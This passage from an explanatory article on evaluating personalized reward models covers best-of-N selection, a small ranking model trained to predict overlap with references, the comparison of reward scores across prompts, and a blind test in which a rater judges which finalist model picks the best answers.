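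Selecting the best text with the overlap measure itself kept improving results up to 64 candidates. The best of four general reward models achieved less than 12% of that improvement on eight of the nine datasets and at most 23% on the ninth. On the three question-answering datasets, it did no better than taking the first answer. For paper titles, one reward model's choice from 64 candidates was clearly worse than a single sample. By the earlier calculation, a reward model that gains nothing from a larger pool has a correlation of about zero with the rater's rewards.

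The researchers then trained a small ranking model, with about 3 million parameters, to predict each candidate's overlap with the reference. It takes as input the language model's internal representations of the prompt, the user's profile and each candidate, so it doesn't have to process the text again. It beat the general reward models on every dataset and continued to improve on most of them as the pool of candidates grew. A larger version captured between 12% and 66% of the available gain.

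These results probably exaggerate how much a rater could gain. Using the same measure to select and grade answers will always show improvement in a larger pool, even if the measure is pure noise. The top candidate under BLEU, another measure of word overlap, matched the original measure's top candidate in only 12% to 37% of pools. With this much disagreement between two similar measures, the rater's favorite could easily be a third candidate. But the ranking model also beat the general reward models on BLEU, which it had not trained on, so it had learned something beyond the original measure.

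The selector apparently learned little that was specific to the individual. On the recommendation datasets, the researchers gave each user's selector another user's profile or fitted weights, and the average overlap hardly changed. The same was true of PAL, PReF and LoRe. The researchers attribute this to the language model having already used the profile when writing the candidates, which left the selector little personal preference to apply. This is consistent with Zervas's finding that stating a user's preferences in the prompt did about as well as routing.

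### Comparing scores across prompts

Some uses of a reward model require comparing answers to different prompts. A program might choose the ten summaries a rater would like most out of summaries of 200 news articles, or pick examples for training a personal language model. If two answers to one prompt score 5 and 4, and two answers to another score 3 and 2, a program that keeps the best two takes both from the first prompt. If the model scored both answers to the second prompt 4 points higher, the program would take those two instead. Neither pairwise accuracy nor best-of-N selection would reveal the change, because the order within each prompt is the same.

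In the Poolwise test by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, a reward model selects a fixed share of all the answers, usually 30%, and the test measures how highly people rated them. With six public reward models, the selected answers had average helpfulness ratings of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then adjusted each reward model score by subtracting the average score of other answers to the same prompt. This didn't change how answers to the same prompt ranked against each other, but it lowered the average rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

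Training on each prompt's average rating raised the selected answers' average rating by 0.12 points but lowered the share of pairs ordered correctly from 76.1% to 75.3%.

These ratings came from many annotators, but a single rater's comparisons have the same gap, because choosing between two answers to a prompt doesn't show whether either is good. Someone who wants a model to compare answers across prompts should give ratings as well, or compare answers to different prompts.

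### Letting the rater judge the finalists' choices

Since accuracy is an uncertain guide, anyone choosing between two or three finalists should test them in the way they will be used:

1. Collect new prompts of the kind the rater normally sends.
2. Have the language model that the rater will use write the usual number of answers to each.
3. Let each finalist pick its favorite. Include the pick of a good pooled model and a random pick.
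4. Show the rater the picks in random order, without saying which model chose them, and ask which is best.

If the reward model will steer the writing, the rater should compare the steered answers with each other and with an answer the language model wrote from a prompt containing some of the rater's favorite past answers.

The test doesn't require many questions. The rater can skip any prompt where both finalists pick the same answer, which happens less often when they choose among 16 answers than between two. If the rater prefers one finalist's picks 60% of the time, that finalist has about an 87% chance of being ahead after 40 choices. If the rater doesn't prefer either finalist's picks to randomly chosen answers, neither model is worth using, however accurate it was on past comparisons.

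The rater has to judge the answers, because *UXBench Pro* (2026) found that the apparent value of personalization depended strongly on whether the evaluator knew the user. Personalized answers won 62.8% of comparisons for users it classed as expressive but only 38.1% for those classed as light responders, so an average over many people may not apply to an individual rater.

Several studies have run tests like this, including the blind trial by Kirk and colleagues. In the experiment by Pădurean and colleagues, a whole session, including the final blind comparison, took only about seven and a half minutes. In *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, participants tried two selected models side by side, but saw the models' details and each selection method's cost before giving their ratings. Revealing this information afterwards would be better, because a rater who knows one model is more expensive may expect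 it to be better.
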